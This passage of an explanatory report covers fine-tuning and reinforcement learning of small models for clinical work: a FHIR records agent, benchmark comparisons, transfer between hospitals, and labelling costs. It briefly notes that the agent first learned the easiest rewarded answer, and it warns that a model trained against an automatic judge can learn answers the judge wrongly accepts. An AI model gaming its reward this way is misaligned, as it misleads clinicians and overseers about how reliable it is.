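The agent had two tools. One retrieved every resource of a chosen type for a patient, such as all Observations, and the other ran Python code to filter or sort the results or calculate with them. The agent submitted its answer with a "finish" action. During training, it had at most six turns per question.

#### The reward and the update

An attempt earned a reward of 1 if the answer was in the required format and another model, Qwen2.5 with 72 billion parameters, judged it correct. Otherwise it earned 0. The agent attempted each question eight times, and the training program compared each attempt with the rest of its group:

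advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of the eight attempts are right. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the advantage is (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.73 for each right attempt and −0.58 for each wrong one. The program then makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and limits how much each update can change the model.

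| Right attempts out of 8 | Advantage of a right attempt | Advantage of a wrong attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | 0.38 | −2.65 |
| 0 or 8 | No information | No information |

Rare successes therefore have a large effect. If all eight attempts in a group are right or all are wrong, the program has no basis for ranking them. Two versions of the training that kept such groups reached 64% and 62% accuracy. When the researchers filtered these groups out of the second version, its accuracy rose to 77% in fewer steps.

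#### Results on 424 questions

| Model | Average accuracy | Right at least once in five runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 11.1% | 29.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 19.7% | 47.2% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 32.5% | 53.8% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 39.3% | 68.6% |
| o4-mini (hosted) | 46.9% | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash (hosted) | 51.9% | – |
| GLM-5, 744 billion (open-weight, used through an API) | 58.7% | – |
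| Qwen3, 8 billion, after training | 76.7% | 79.7% |

The trained model beat models many times its size, and its results were more consistent than before training. It got almost the same questions right in every run, which suits routine use. But most of its remaining errors are therefore systematic, so a hospital would catch few of them by running the agent twice and comparing the answers.

The small untrained models scored low partly because they had trouble using the tools and finishing tasks. For 110 of the 424 questions, the right answer was that the record contained nothing relevant. A program that always gave that answer could have scored about 26%, more than either the 4- or the 8-billion-parameter model scored without training. The trained agent first learned to give this answer, because it was the easiest way to earn a reward, and only later improved at questions that required searching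 the record.

The researchers conclude that before training the model had enough capacity but lacked specialisation, and that training taught it this server's conventions. Under one such convention, a prescription may refer to a separate resource that contains the drug's name, so the model has to retrieve both. Even after training, the model followed these references unreliably.

The comparison with hosted models favours the trained model, because the hosted models had no training on this server. The researchers didn't test whether a hosted model would match it if the prompt explained the server's conventions. The server also held records for only 100 patients, so the training and test questions probably concerned the same people. The researchers used the same 424 questions to compare their training methods and to report the final score.

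A doctor agreed with the judging model on 96.2% of answers, but those answers came from the version that scored 64%. A model trained against an automatic judge can learn to write answers that the judge wrongly accepts, so the final version needs its own check. The researchers consider 77% well below the reliability required for high-stakes clinical use.

### Training for medicine in general

*Cura 1T* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes a trillion-parameter model that is far too large for most hospitals to run, but its failures before training were much like those of small models. Actava AI started from the open-weight Kimi K2.6, which completed 84.7% of the tasks in MedAgentBench. This base model often chose the right clinical action but filled in a field incorrectly. In one case, it marked an orthopaedic referral "routine" when the task required "stat" (immediate).

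After training on synthetic examples of such requests, Cura 1T completed 94.0% of the 300 test tasks, one task more than Claude Opus 4.8 (93.7%). The developers kept the test questions out of the training data, but they used the model's failures on them to design new training examples and its scores to decide which changes to keep. The score is therefore a better measure of how the model performs on this test than of how it would perform on other hospitals' records.

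Narrow training also damaged other abilities. One round raised the average score on a test of medical conversations but made the model worse on some questions it had answered well. For example, the model shortened the billing code for sciatica from M54.30 to the incomplete M54.3. Chen and colleagues reversed that round and later added examples of tasks the model could already do to the training data. A hospital that uses one model for several tasks should rerun all its tests after training the model for any one of them.

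#### Medical versions of smaller models

In *Medmarks*, Warner and colleagues found that medical versions of open-weight models usually beat the general models they came from. The average win rate rose from 0.321 to 0.378 for the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 and from 0.461 to 0.502 for the 27-billion-parameter version. The result for AntAngelMed is less clear. The paper's text reports a rise from the base model's 0.517 to 0.552, but a table gives 0.489 and 0.487, almost no difference.

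Newer general models can also outperform medical ones. Baichuan M2, a 32-billion-parameter medical model, scored slightly below the general Qwen3 30B-A3B Thinking on questions with checkable answers, but it did better on open-ended ones.

The Strata results seem to contradict these gains. Two medical models, UltraMedical and PMC-LLaMA, got every field right in only 39.1% and 16.7% of reports, compared with 55.8% for the untrained Llama 3.1. Both are built on older Llama models, which explains some of the gap. The tests also measure different abilities. *Medmarks* relies heavily on exam questions and accepts loosely formatted answers, while extraction requires a model to follow each hospital's rules. For extraction, a hospital should probably start with a recent general model and train it on its own reports.

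### Using a trained model at another hospital

The training methods will probably transfer to other hospitals more easily than the trained models. Liu and colleagues deliberately built a separate model for each research database rather than one that worked everywhere. The dental and radiology models each came from a single institution, and neither team tested its model elsewhere.

The best evidence on transfer comes from Woo and colleagues, who tested their models on notes from a second Boston hospital system that were not used in training. The trained 8-billion-parameter model still beat its untrained version but not the 70-billion-parameter teacher, which it had beaten on notes from the first hospital. Versions trained without unanswerable questions or supporting passages did worse than the untrained model. The questions also differed between the two tests, so the change of hospital may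 not explain the whole drop.

An agent trained on one FHIR server may transfer even less well, because two hospitals can store the same fact in different fields or under different codes. The agent may then search the wrong place on another server. The FHIR researchers did not test a second server.

Moving a model to different serving software can also change its results. *How Small Can You Go?* (2026) tested small fine-tuned models that extract merchants' names from bank transactions. Most performed about as well on a commercial hosting service as they had on the researchers' own machines, but the Aya model did much worse, for reasons the study didn't identify.

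A hospital that receives an adapter from elsewhere can compare it with the original model on about a hundred of the hospital's own labelled reports. If the adapter does no better, the hospital can train a new one on those reports. Sharing an adapter may expose patient text that it memorised in training.

### The cost of labels and upkeep

Labelling reports for training adds to the staff time that testing already takes. Suppose a hospital labels 100 reports for training, 100 for choosing settings and 200 for testing, and two people read each test report. At two minutes each and $80 an hour, the 600 readings take 20 hours and cost $1,600, compared with about $2 for a training run like those in the Strata study. Even with 200 test reports, a measured accuracy of 90% has a margin of error of about 4 percentage points.

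Agreeing on the labelling rules takes additional time. Four dentists labelled the 200 dental training notes in four rounds and discussed their disagreements after each. Their agreement rose from 62% in the second round to 85% in the fourth. A hospital that skips these discussions will train its model on inconsistent labels and have no reliable way to score it.

Reinforcement learning costs much more. Training for 3,000 steps with eight attempts per question would take 192,000 runs of the agent if each step covered eight questions. The judging model alone needs about 144 GB of memory at 16-bit precision. The hospital would also need a test copy of its records server and a large set of questions with known answers. Few small hospitals could justify this for one agent, but a records vendor might do it for many customers that use the same system.

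A trained model also needs maintenance. An adapter works only with the model it was trained for, so the hospital has to train and test again when it moves to a newer model, though it can reuse its labelled reports. This can be worthwhile, since small models keep improving. In *How Small Can You Go?*, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had an F1 score of 96.60% after training, almost the same as the 96.75% of the older Llama 3.1, which has twice as many parameters.

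Changes in medicine can make labels out of date. When a new edition of the staging criteria redefines a tumour stage, staff can often update a prompt by editing a few sentences, but a fine-tuned model may keep giving the old stage until someone relabels the affected reports and retrains it.
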